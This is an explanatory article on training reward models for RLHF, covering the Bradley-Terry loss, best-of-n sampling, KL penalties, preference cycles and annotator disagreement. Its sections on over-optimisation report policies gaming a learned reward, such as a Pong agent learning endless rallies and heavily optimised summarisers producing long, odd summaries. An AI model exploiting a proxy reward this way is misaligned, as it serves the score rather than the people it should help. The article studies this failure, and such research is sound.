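# Training reward models: the Bradley-Terry loss, validation, and ensembles against over-optimisation

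## What a reward model is and how it is used

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how well people would like that response. Developers train it on human judgements, then use its scores in place of those judgements while they improve a language model. They do this because human judgements are expensive to collect. People can compare tens of thousands of responses, but a single training run may need scores for a million.

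The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In reinforcement learning, a system produces outputs, receives a reward for each, and shifts towards those that scored higher. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. In the last step, the language model is called the *policy*. Lambert also describes a newer method that rewards a model for answers a program can verify, as in mathematics. Reward models are used where a program cannot check the answer, for instance in judging the tone of a reply or the usefulness of a summary.

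The method's modern form began with simulated robots and Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents that never saw the task's own reward. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the one they preferred, and a small group of networks learned a reward from those choices. With about 700 comparisons, the robots performed nearly as well as with ordinary reinforcement learning on the real reward. With 900, one of them learned to do backflips, for which nobody had written a reward. The Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 comparisons. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the method to language, using summaries of Reddit posts. Labellers preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time. For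 a model ten times the size that had only imitated human summaries, the figure was 43%. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the method from summaries to instructions of every kind. Their labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

### Comparisons instead of grades

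Christiano and colleagues chose to train a reward model on comparisons rather than grades, mainly because people found it much easier to compare consistently than to grade consistently. To grade consistently, annotators must all use the same scale and keep it steady from one item to the next, which isn't necessary when they compare two items side by side.

The researchers also tested whether comparisons help without human inconsistency. Using a simulated annotator, they trained one network on the exact total reward of each clip and another only on which of two clips had the higher total. On the robotics tasks, the network trained on comparisons did much better, probably because the size of the rewards varied so widely that exact totals were hard to fit. On Atari, where the researchers had reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither method was consistently better. So the main reason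 to use comparisons is that people are more consistent when comparing items than when scoring them. A drawback is that comparisons don't show whether either item is any good.

Stiennon and colleagues published a comparison that shows how a preference pair is created. A veterinary assistant writes on Reddit that the usual flea treatments have stopped working on the family's dogs. Only a drug called Comfortis helps, and the writer worries about its side effects. The language model produces two summaries of the post, neither quite accurate. According to the first, fleas are becoming resistant to most products, including Comfortis, and the writer wants something that lasts. According to the second, nothing has worked and Comfortis is not a long-term solution.

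The labeller first reads each summary without the post and writes down what it seems to mean, which exposes ambiguities that someone who already knew the story would miss. Then, with the post in view, the labeller marks on a nine-point scale which summary is better and how confident they are. The comparison adds a record to the training set containing the post, the preferred summary and the rejected summary. The loss that Stiennon and colleagues used depends only on which summary was preferred, so the labeller's confidence has no effect on it.

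Ouyang and colleagues sped up the collection of comparisons by having labellers rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36.

Labellers often disagree at this stage. In the summary project they agreed on 72% of the training comparisons, and Ouyang and colleagues measured a similar rate, 72.6%. In one hard case, a post about the anxiety of shopping for a wedding dress, four labellers chose a summary that caught the mood but misstated a fact, and three chose an accurate one that missed the point. Most pairs went to only one labeller, so a case like this would have entered the training set as a plain win for whichever summary that person preferred. Taking the majority of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team generally preferred to collect labels for new pairs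 instead.

### From language model to scoring model

Nearly all reward models start life as language models. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes for each token a long vector of numbers, the hidden state. Its output layer turns the last hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores predict what comes next. To build a reward model, developers take that layer off and attach a linear layer with a single output:

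r(x, y) = w · h + b

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, h is the hidden state at the last token, and w and b are the weights of the new layer. The score uses the last token because the model processes text from left to right, so only that token's hidden state depends on the whole prompt and response. The code Lambert gives finds the last real token and skips the padding that brings short texts up to a common length.

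The rest of the network starts from its existing weights, which already represent many features of language and the world. Training has to teach it which of those features people care about. The starting network has usually already been trained on human demonstrations. Stiennon and colleagues added a randomly initialised output to their summariser, and Ouyang and colleagues did much the same with a model of 6 billion parameters.

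During training, the network scores the two responses in a pair separately. The Bradley-Terry model converts the difference between the scores into a probability that people prefer the first response. The loss depends only on this difference, so adding the same number to every score does not change the loss. Both teams therefore shifted their scores after training so that human-written responses averaged zero. Two related designs learn from correctness labels instead of preferences. An outcome reward model estimates at every token whether the final answer will be right, and a process reward model scores each step of the reasoning.

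### Choosing the best of n

The simplest way to use the scores is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses to a prompt from the policy, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. It requires no further training, but each answer takes n generations.

The responses that survive this selection follow a different distribution from the policy's ordinary ones, and researchers measure the difference as a KL divergence. For each response, take the logarithm of how many times more probable it is under the new distribution than under the old one; the KL divergence is the average of that quantity over responses from the new distribution. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and zero means that nothing has changed. For best-of-n there is a short formula:

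KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Suppose everything the policy could write is ranked by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. An ordinary sample is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale. The best of n samples falls below a point u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density at u is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the policy is the average log of this density over best-of-n samples, or log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

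The formula gives about 1.8 nats for n = 16 and about 8.4 for n = 12,500, so taking nearly 800 times as many samples adds 6.6 nats.

The formula is only an upper bound, although many papers treat it as exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved this, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extended the result. If a model has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad, the KL divergence cannot exceed log 2, about 0.7 nats, however many samples one draws, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is close to exact when n² times the probability of the most likely response is far below one. At n = 12,500, that probability must be far below one in 156 million, which is plausible for a paragraph of text but not for a yes-or-no answer.

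Beirami and colleagues also showed that best-of-n beats an ordinary sample at most n/(n + 1) of the time, or 94% for n = 16. This win rate is measured with the same reward used to select the best-of-n sample.

### Training the policy against the score

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, so that a single sample scores well. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Left to run, this would drive the policy towards whatever text the reward model happens to score highest. Stiennon and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the score:

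R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

In this objective, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to the response, π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm, averaged over the policy's own responses, is the KL divergence from the starting model. With β at 0.05, the value in their main runs, a response that training has made 20 times more probable loses about 0.15 points, which outweighs a gain of 0.1 points from a change of wording.

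They used the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering, and to keep its responses similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most reliable. Small changes in β greatly affect how far the policy moves. With the same reward model, the policy ended 3.8 nats from its starting point at a β of 0.10, 9.4 nats at 0.07, and 19 nats at 0.05.

The mathematics of the objective explains why. As Beirami and colleagues set out, the ideal policy multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. At β = 0.05, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds relative to other responses by e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. Real training runs stop far short of that ideal, but they still push the policy towards responses with higher reward, and they push just as strongly when the reward model has awarded the points by mistake.

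Ouyang and colleagues applied the KL penalty at each token to reduce over-optimisation of the reward model. It is less clear whether the penalty helps beyond keeping the policy close to its starting point. In the simulations in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), at a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the reward model's score but did not measurably improve quality.

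The same KL divergence also corresponds to different amounts of optimisation in the two methods. Stiennon and colleagues found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning produced summaries of similar quality at the same average score, although reinforcement learning had moved the policy farther. Gao, Schulman and Hilton likewise found that reinforcement learning uses more KL divergence during both the improvement and the later decline. A KL divergence of 8 nats therefore means very heavy selection under best-of-n but a fairly modest reinforcement learning run.

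### Proxy reward, true reward and over-optimisation

The score of a learned reward model is called a *proxy reward* because it stands in for what people want. Stiennon and colleagues compared their reward models' scores for the title of a post with their scores for the same title pasted in twice. The smaller model scored the single title higher 84.6% of the time and the larger one only 58.4%, so the larger model's proxy reward often went up for a pointless repetition.

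The *true reward* is how good the response is by the standards of the people it should serve. For the flea post, that means how well a summary would inform a reader who had never seen the original. Nobody observes the true reward directly, and a labeller's verdict is a noisy measurement of it.

*Over-optimisation* is the stage at which the proxy reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. For example, when Christiano and colleagues trained an agent to play Pong using only comparisons collected at the start of training, the learned reward captured only part of the game. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies.

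Stiennon and colleagues measured the same thing in language. They trained a series of policies against an early reward model with progressively weaker penalties, and had labellers compare the summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, human approval fell behind the reward model's prediction, and eventually the two moved in opposite directions. The most heavily optimised policy wrote long, odd, poor summaries that still gave the gist of the post.

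*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes in general terms how true reward changes when a policy maximises the proxy reward within a KL budget K. True reward at first grows roughly as the square root of K, then declines past some turning point. Since the proxy is learned from a finite number of comparisons, the turning point has to depend on that number.

An *ensemble* is several reward models whose scores developers combine into one. If three models give a response 2, 2 and −1 points, a developer using only the first would think the response was excellent. The average is 1, and the spread warns the developer that at least one model is wrong. Christiano and colleagues already averaged three predictors, each trained on its own random resample of the comparisons, and used their disagreement to decide which clips people should compare next. Developers use ensembles against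 over-optimisation in the hope that separately trained models make different mistakes, so that a bad response is less likely to get a high score from all of them.

### The kinds of evidence

Researchers cannot observe true reward, so every kind of study has to work around this. Theory establishes what follows from stated assumptions, but a real model may not meet them, as with the best-of-n formula when answers are short. Developers' reports describe what worked in large systems, but developers seldom change one thing at a time. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, acknowledge that they had no systematic plan for which policies to draw their summaries from. To credit an effect to a particular loss function, researchers need controlled comparisons that hold the data and the starting model fixed. Benchmark studies test many reward models on the same labelled pairs. They show which model is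 most accurate on those pairs, but not whether it also trains the best policy.

Over-optimisation is harder to study because true quality has to be measured repeatedly as the optimisation proceeds. Simulations use a gold reward model, a larger reward model that replaces the annotators. It labels the training pairs and can later score any response. Strictly, the findings apply only to an annotator whose preferences a neural network can fully represent. Experiments on human preference data keep the real disagreements, which affect more than a quarter of the pairs in the projects above, but new human labels are expensive, so the measurements are coarser. The results differ most for ensembles, which nearly eliminate over-optimisation in simulations but only reduce it on human data.

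## The Bradley-Terry model and the loss derived from it

If two responses to the same prompt, A and B, have scores r_A and r_B, the Bradley-Terry model gives this probability that a person prefers A:

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, which equals one half when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as A's lead grows. For example, scores of 1.2 for A and 0.4 for B give a probability of 0.69 that people prefer A. An equivalent form is e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)), so each response has a positive strength, e^r, and its probability of being preferred is its share of the total strength.

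*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the formula to Zermelo, who used it in 1928 to rate chess players. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and Luce derived it from an axiom about choice in 1959. The paper collects about two dozen derivations. The derivation best suited to reward models starts from the assumption that judgements are noisy.

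### Scores plus noise

Thurstone proposed in 1927 that people perceive quality with some error. When a person compares A and B, the apparent quality of each is its score plus a random error, and the person picks whichever appears better. The probability that the person picks A then depends on how the errors are distributed.

Thurstone assumed that the errors were Gaussian. The difference between two Gaussian errors is also Gaussian, so A wins with probability Φ((r_A − r_B)/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and s is the standard deviation of the difference.

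The logistic function comes from Gumbel errors, which follow a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. Write a for e^(r_A) and b for e^(r_B). With Gumbel errors, A's apparent quality stays below a value t with probability exp(−a·e^(−t)), and B's with probability exp(−b·e^(−t)). A wins if its apparent quality lands on some t while B's lands below it. Summing over every t gives

P(A over B) = ∫ a·e^(−t) · exp(−a·e^(−t)) · exp(−b·e^(−t)) dt = a / (a + b)

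The integrand is the density of A's apparent quality times the probability that B's apparent quality is lower. This product equals a/(a + b) times another Gumbel density. Since a density integrates to 1, the integral equals a/(a + b), which is the Bradley-Terry formula.

Hamilton and colleagues report a psychological argument for each choice of error distribution. If an impression averages many small stimuli, the errors are roughly Gaussian, and if the strongest stimulus dominates, they are usually Gumbel. It is hard to say which better describes someone reading two summaries, but the choice seldom matters because the fitted models are usually very similar. At a score gap of 0.8, the stronger response wins with probability 0.69 under the logistic model and 0.67 under a Gaussian model with the same spread. The models differ more at large gaps. At a gap of 8, the weaker response wins about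 once in 3,000 comparisons under the logistic model and about once in 190,000 under the Gaussian, so a single careless label distorts a Gaussian fit more.

Reward-model datasets seldom show the same person judging the same pair repeatedly, so it is unclear what the noise represents. In one interpretation, from *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024), each response has a fixed score, each annotator has a fixed bias for or against each response, and the only randomness is in which annotator judges the pair. The Bradley-Terry model follows if the biases are independent draws from Gumbel distributions of equal width. A probability of 0.69 then means that 69% of annotators prefer A.

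The model also implies that odds multiply. If people prefer A to B by 2 to 1 and B to C by 3 to 1, then under the model they must prefer A to C by 6 to 1. One can check this without knowing any scores, and human judgements need not satisfy it.

### The loss and its gradient

To fit the scores, developers use maximum likelihood: they look for the network weights that make the labels in the dataset as probable as possible. If the comparisons are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of its labels. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign turns a quantity to maximise into one to minimise. For one preference pair with preferred response y_w and rejected response y_l, the loss is

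L = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Training minimises the average of L over all pairs. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls this the default objective for reward modelling on pairwise data.

If Δ = r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) is the score gap, the derivative of the loss with respect to Δ is −(1 − σ(Δ)). The factor 1 − σ(Δ) is the model's probability for the opposite label. It weights each pair's gradient, so the update increases Δ more strongly when the model assigned the observed label a lower probability.

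| Score gap | Predicted probability of the label | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −0.8 | 0.31 | 1.17 | 0.69 |
| −4 | 0.02 | 4.02 | 0.98 |

With the earlier scores of 1.2 and 0.4, the loss is 0.37 and the weight is 0.31 if the annotator preferred the response scored 1.2. If the annotator preferred the response scored 0.4, the gap is −0.8, the loss is 1.17 and the weight is 0.69. The weight never exceeds 1, however wrong the model was, which limits how much one bad label can change the scores. Under Thurstone's Gaussian errors, the corresponding weight keeps growing as the gap becomes more negative.

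By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights is −(1 − σ(Δ)) times the difference between the gradients of the two scores. For the output layer, r = w·h + b, that difference with respect to w is h_w − h_l, where h_w and h_l are the two hidden states. The constant b cancels from Δ, so preference pairs don't train it.

*When Distance Distracts* (2025) points out that two pairs the model gets equally wrong can receive very different updates, because the size of the update also depends on how far apart the two responses' hidden states are. Suppose only the output layer learns, with a step size of 0.1, and the reward gap is 0.8. One step widens the gap by 0.1 × 0.31 × the squared distance between the hidden states, which is 0.12 if they are 2 units apart but only 0.0012 if they are 0.2 units apart. Responses that differ in meaning and style tend to be far apart,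 while a correct answer and an incorrect one that reads much like it tend to be close, so training is slow on the pairs where a careful reward model would be most useful.

### From pairs to rankings

Luce's axiom extends the model to more than two responses by assuming that the relative odds of choosing A or B do not depend on the other responses available. Someone choosing the best response from any set then picks A with probability e^(r_A) divided by the sum of e^r over the set. The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of such choices, in which the person picks the best response, removes it, picks the best of the rest, and so on.

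If three responses score 1.2, 0.4 and −0.5, the first ranks top with probability 0.61, and the second then beats the third with probability 0.71. The full ranking therefore has probability 0.61 × 0.71, or 0.44, which gives a loss of 0.83.

Ouyang and colleagues instead applied the pairwise loss to every pair in a ranking. For the same three responses, the three pairwise probabilities are 0.69, 0.85 and 0.71, and their product is 0.41. This is lower than the Plackett-Luce probability because treating the pairs as independent assigns 15% of the probability to cycles, which no ranking can contain. In a cycle, the labeller might prefer the first response to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. If rankings follow Plackett-Luce, though, every pair within them follows Bradley-Terry, and with enough data both methods give the same scores.

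The axiom is least plausible when some responses are near copies of each other. Suppose three responses have equal scores and two of them are paraphrases of the same answer. Under the model, there is a two-thirds chance that one of the paraphrases comes first. A person with no preference between the two underlying answers would presumably choose each half the time.

### What comparisons leave open

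The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so scores of 1.2 and 0.4 fit exactly as well as 4.2 and 3.4. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, and the constant can differ between prompts. Shifting all scores so that human-written responses average zero therefore fixes only the overall average, and a response that scores 4 on one prompt is not necessarily better than one that scores 1 on another.

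Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't affect the choice between responses to that prompt. Best-of-n compares scores only within a prompt, and the ideal policy under a KL penalty doesn't change either, because normalising its probabilities for each prompt cancels the constant. The constant matters when someone compares scores across prompts, for example to discard every training example below a threshold. Some developers add a centring penalty to keep scores near zero, which selects one of the many equivalent solutions.

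Comparisons determine the size of the gaps between scores, but only in units of the spread of the annotators' errors. If that spread halved, the fitted gaps would double even though the responses were the same. Doubling every score has the same effect on reinforcement learning as halving the KL coefficient β, so a value of β that suits one reward model may be far too weak for another. The 72.6% agreement between labellers that Ouyang and colleagues measured gives a sense of the scale. If all pairs were equally hard, two labellers who agree that often would each choose the better response about 84% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.6.

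Noise in the labels therefore keeps the reward gaps finite. If 70% of annotators prefer A to B, the best-fitting gap is log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, and any larger gap increases the loss. If everyone prefers A, there is no best gap, because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, from 0.0067 at a gap of 5 to 0.000045 at 10, without ever reaching zero. Training then widens the gap for as long as it runs.

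Hamilton and colleagues cite Ford's condition that scores are finite if and only if, however one divides the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten an item in the other. Ordinary preference data fall far short of this condition. Most responses appear in one pair with one label, so the preferred response has never lost, and fitting a separate score for each response would make the scores diverge even if the annotators were very noisy. Nearly the same problem arises with a network that can memorise its training pairs. Developers can add a small penalty on squared scores or stop training early. For a single unanimous pair, a penalty of 0.05 times the sum of the two squared scores limits the gap between the scores to about 2.1.

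### Cycles and a rule for ranking

Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each time by 70% to 30%. This can happen if A is more accurate than B, B is better written than C, and C is more complete than A, and readers respond to whichever difference stands out. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences, because r_A > r_B and r_B > r_C imply r_A > r_C.

The loss is at its minimum when its derivative is zero, which happens when each response's expected number of wins under the model equals its actual number of wins. In the cycle, each response wins 70% of its comparisons with one rival and 30% with the other, so it wins half overall. Equal scores satisfy the condition, and because the loss is convex, they are the only solution up to an added constant. The fitted model therefore predicts 50% for every pair, even though one response in each pair wins 70% of the time. Its average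 loss is 0.69, whereas the correct probabilities would give 0.61.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) treats this as a basic limit of the model, and *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) proposes an alternative that avoids it. Its general preference model gives each response a vector instead of a number. The preference between two responses is a function of their vectors that changes sign when the vectors are swapped. Built on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, it predicted cyclic preferences almost perfectly and far better than a Bradley-Terry model did. The test used preferences chosen for being cyclic, so it doesn't show how common they are in ordinary data. With this model, a response no longer has a score of its own to maximise, so one has to specify what it is competing against.

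Even when majority preferences contain no cycles, the fitted order can contradict them. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example with three responses, which can be illustrated with numbers. If 55% of people prefer A to B, 55% prefer A to C, and 73% prefer B to C, the order A, B, C agrees with every majority. Yet with C's score fixed at zero, the best-fitting scores are about 0.52 for A and 0.63 for B. B scores higher because its large win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A, giving it more wins in total.

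Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and no restriction on the scores, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their average probability of beating the alternatives. Voting theory calls this the Borda count. The proof uses the condition that each response's expected wins under the fitted model equal its actual wins. Expected wins rise with a response's score and depend on nothing else that differs between responses, so the response with more actual wins must have the higher score. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), the connection goes back to Zermelo, but he and those who rediscovered it assumed that the comparisons follow a Bradley-Terry model. Siththaranjan and colleagues did not assume this, so their result also applies when the model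 is wrong.

Under the Borda count, a response's rank depends on its opponents. If annotators compare random draws from a policy, frequent kinds of response count for more in the average win rate. Changing the policy that supplies the pairs can change the order of two responses even if annotators' preferences stay the same. This cannot happen if the data follow the Bradley-Terry model.

### People who want different things

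The derivation from annotators' biases assumed that the biases are independent from one response to the next. They aren't if annotators fall into groups with different needs.

Suppose 60% of annotators have a utility gap of +2 in favour of A, and 40% have a gap of −4. On average, A is worse by 0.4, since 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4. But the larger group chooses A 88% of the time and the smaller group 2% of the time, so A wins 53.6% of all comparisons. The fitted gap is log(0.536/0.464), or about +0.14, so the reward model scores A higher even though its average utility is lower.

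This happens because a comparison records which response an annotator chose, not how strongly they preferred it. An annotator with a gap of −4 already chooses B almost every time, so a stronger preference can hardly change their choices. If the minority's gap were −40, A's average disadvantage would grow to 14.8, but the fitted gap would only shrink to +0.11.

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a federal grant for low-income students, but a few users need the grant badly. Training on comparisons would make the chatbot mention the grant less, which would save most users a moment's reading but might keep the others from affording college.

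The researchers also proved that no method can always recover average utility from such comparisons, however many there are, if it doesn't know which group each annotator belongs to. Different groups can produce identical comparison data and still have different averages. The problem is therefore in the data, and a better loss would not fix it. However, they found that the fitted order matches the order of average utility if deviations from the average are independent and identically distributed across responses and the distribution is not too unusual.

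Average utility may not be the right target. It requires comparing how strongly different people feel, and it gives great influence to anyone with extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge could be dangerous. The Borda count limits that influence, but as in elections, annotators can sometimes get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences.

In one experiment, researchers trained three reward models on a dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They then gave each model pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into producing something harmful. Each pair contained one safe response and one harmful one.

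The model trained only on helpfulness labels scored the harmful response higher in 52.4% of the pairs, the model trained only on harmlessness labels in 3.7%, and the model trained on both in 25.1%. However, the harmlessness model picked the more helpful of two answers to an ordinary question only 49.5% of the time, no better than chance, while the combined model did so 68.2% of the time. Because the combined model uses a single score for both helpfulness and harmlessness, its scores reflect a compromise that neither group of annotators had expressed.

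To address this, they predicted a distribution of scores for each response, wide where annotators seem to apply different standards. Scoring each response by the 1% quantile of its distribution reduced the harmful choices to 13.4% in the better of two versions, with 66.2% accuracy on helpfulness. They only scored existing responses and did not train a policy against the new scores.

Lambert goes further in *Lecture 8*, from his RLHF course. The usual justification for giving each option a single utility is the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, which requires, among other things, that preferences be complete and transitive. Lambert argues that essentially none of its conditions hold in RLHF: preferences drift during labelling, depend on how the question is framed, become intransitive when the choices are complex, and have several dimensions that the score compresses into one. This is a good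 reason not to read the score as a measurement of utility, but we would have to train the resulting policies to learn how much worse they are.

### Why one comparison per response can be enough

The method raises a more basic puzzle even if every annotator agrees with the model. Bradley and Terry's approach estimates a separate score for each competitor from many matches. Sun and colleagues contrast this with reward modelling. In a chatbot arena, where people vote between the answers of two anonymous language models, the competitors are the language models. One arena compared 130 of them in 1.7 million matches, an average of more than 26,000 each. In a preference dataset, the competitors are individual responses, and N responses typically get only N/2 comparisons, although in theory estimating N separate scores from random pairs takes on the order of N log N. Even perfect scores for the training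 responses would not give a developer a score for a new one.

A reward model estimates a function from a response's features to its score, rather than a separate score for each response, so every comparison provides information about that function. Sports statisticians did something similar when they predicted a new team's strength from its line-up or budget. In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of features, and fitting the Bradley-Terry model amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. If the winning responses in thousands of unrelated pairs tend to be more specific than the losing ones, the weight on specificity rises, and the model can use that weight to score a response it has never seen. A reward model does the same with the hidden state in place of hand-picked features.

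Sun and colleagues proved that this works in the limit for a neural network that takes a fixed embedding (a vector that represents the prompt and response) and outputs a score. If the true reward is a sufficiently smooth function of the embedding, the network has a suitable size, and training comes close enough to the lowest possible loss, the error in the predicted preference probabilities shrinks towards zero as the number of comparisons grows. The differences between scores then also approach the true differences in reward.

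The theorem's error bound falls with the number of comparisons n roughly as n^(−k/(k + d)), where d is the dimension of the embedding and k grows with the smoothness of the true reward. The bound therefore falls much more slowly when the embedding has many dimensions. With k = 4 and 10 dimensions, a hundred times more data reduces the bound by almost three quarters. With 3,072 dimensions, the length of the hidden state in one 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the reduction is 0.6%, and logarithmic factors that the rough formula leaves out would cancel it. The theorem thus shows that the method is sound in principle but doesn't explain why tens of thousands of comparisons are enough in practice. Presumably the features that decide human preferences occupy far fewer dimensions than the hidden state has. Developers also usually train the embedding along with the score, which the theorem does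 not cover.

An error in a predicted probability p becomes an error about 1/(p(1 − p)) times as large in the score gap. This factor is 4 near p = 0.5 and about 100 near p = 0.99, so closely matched pairs give better estimates of the gap. A reward model can be almost right about how often people prefer a good answer to a terrible one and still be far off about the size of the gap between them.

Annotators also mislabel closely matched pairs more often. In an example where response quality follows a Gaussian distribution, Sun and colleagues calculate that the same annotator labels 67% of pairs correctly at one variance and 84% at ten times that variance. They propose comparing responses to different prompts, and prove that under certain symmetry assumptions this increases the share of correct labels, because such responses differ more in quality on average. These comparisons would also fix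 the constants that comparisons within a prompt leave undetermined. The argument assumes that people can compare a poem with tax advice as reliably as two poems, which seems doubtful.

Sun and colleagues also argue that a reward model only has to be *order consistent*, meaning that it ranks responses in the same order as the true reward, and doesn't need correct probabilities. The Bradley-Terry loss can achieve this, and so can an ordinary classifier that predicts whether a response won its comparison. They prove that a model that agrees closely enough with the annotators' labels will also mostly agree with the true order.

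The theorem's guarantee is weak with realistic labels. If a model matches 99.5% of labels and annotators are at least 97.3% reliable on every pair, then with one natural choice of constants, the theorem guarantees the right order for 70% of pairs. Labellers who agree with each other on about 73% of pairs are far less reliable than that, and no model could match 99.5% of their labels.

Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the reward scores, but reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also depends on the gaps between them. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 rank three responses in the same way as scores of 0, 1 and 10, but the ideal policy weights each response by exp(r/β), so the second set of scores concentrates it far more on the top response. Replacing the Bradley-Terry loss with one that only preserves order can therefore change the trained policy even when both reward models rank every pair the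 same way.

### When numerical scores are available

Some datasets contain a number for each response, such as a rating by another language model, but developers often convert the numbers into pairs. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) worked out when this helps by comparing two kinds of regression on the same numerical rewards. Pointwise regression predicts each reward, while pairwise regression predicts the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Both minimise squared errors.

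The central assumption is that the true reward is the sum of a part the model can learn and a part that depends only on the prompt. The prompt-only part may be arbitrarily complicated. For example, a grader might give low marks to every answer to a hard question. Pointwise regression has to fit this part even though it doesn't affect which answer is better, and if the model can't represent it, trying to fit it distorts the learnable part. In pairwise regression the prompt-only part cancels, just as a constant per prompt cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss.

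When the reward function is chosen from a finite list of candidates, Lee and colleagues prove that pairwise regression has the better error bound. Only the pointwise bound contains a term for what the model cannot represent, and this term remains however much data is added. Pairwise regression also makes better use of several responses per prompt. Since a bound can be loose, they also construct a case in which pointwise regression keeps making bad choices as prompts are added, while pairwise regression finds the best response with probability approaching 1 exponentially fast.

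For linear models, neither pointwise nor pairwise regression is always better. Taking differences between responses to the same prompt removes the bias caused by the prompt, but it also discards information. If nearly all responses to a prompt are similar in the feature that matters, their differences contain little signal, whereas the rewards themselves may still reveal the feature's value. In simulations with 200 prompts and eight responses each, pointwise regression chose better responses when the prompt's contribution to the reward was zero. When informative pairs were rare, pairwise regression overtook it as that contribution grew.

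The researchers then tried both methods on language-model responses, using each of three existing reward models in turn to supply the "true" rewards. They fitted linear scores to frozen hidden states for 800 prompts and tested them on 200 others. With 64 or more labelled responses per prompt, pairwise regression had a significantly smaller shortfall in reward from the best available choice for all three reward models. With 512 responses, the shortfall was 9.7% to 24% smaller. Human preference datasets have far fewer responses per prompt, and with so few, the advantage was not established for all three models.

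The proofs cover squared errors on observed numbers. Lee and colleagues leave open whether the same trade-off holds for the Bradley-Terry model's logistic loss. Their results therefore support pairing as a way to remove differences between prompts, but they don't show that the standard loss is the best way to do it.

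## What developers report about training reward models

The Bradley-Terry loss is only a small part of building a reward model. Developers also have to choose a network to start from, decide whose responses annotators compare, clean the labels, group the pairs into batches and decide when to stop training. Their papers are the best source for what they did, but seldom show which choice mattered, because developers rarely change one thing at a time.

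### A complete recipe from 2022

To train their reward model, Ouyang and colleagues took most of their prompts from customers trying out earlier versions of their language model. They dropped prompts that shared a long opening with another, kept at most 200 from any one user, and removed personal information from the training data. They put all of each user's prompts into the same set, whether training, validation or test, so the reward model couldn't do well on the test just because it had been trained on the same customer's requests. The training set had 33,000 prompts. Most of the responses came from models trained on human demonstrations, and some came from policies already trained with reinforcement learning.

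About 40 contractors labelled the data. When labelling training data, they prioritised helpfulness to the user, even when a request was potentially harmful, but in the final evaluations they prioritised truthfulness and harmlessness because the researchers cared most about those. The reward model therefore learned a somewhat different standard from the one the team later used to judge the policy.

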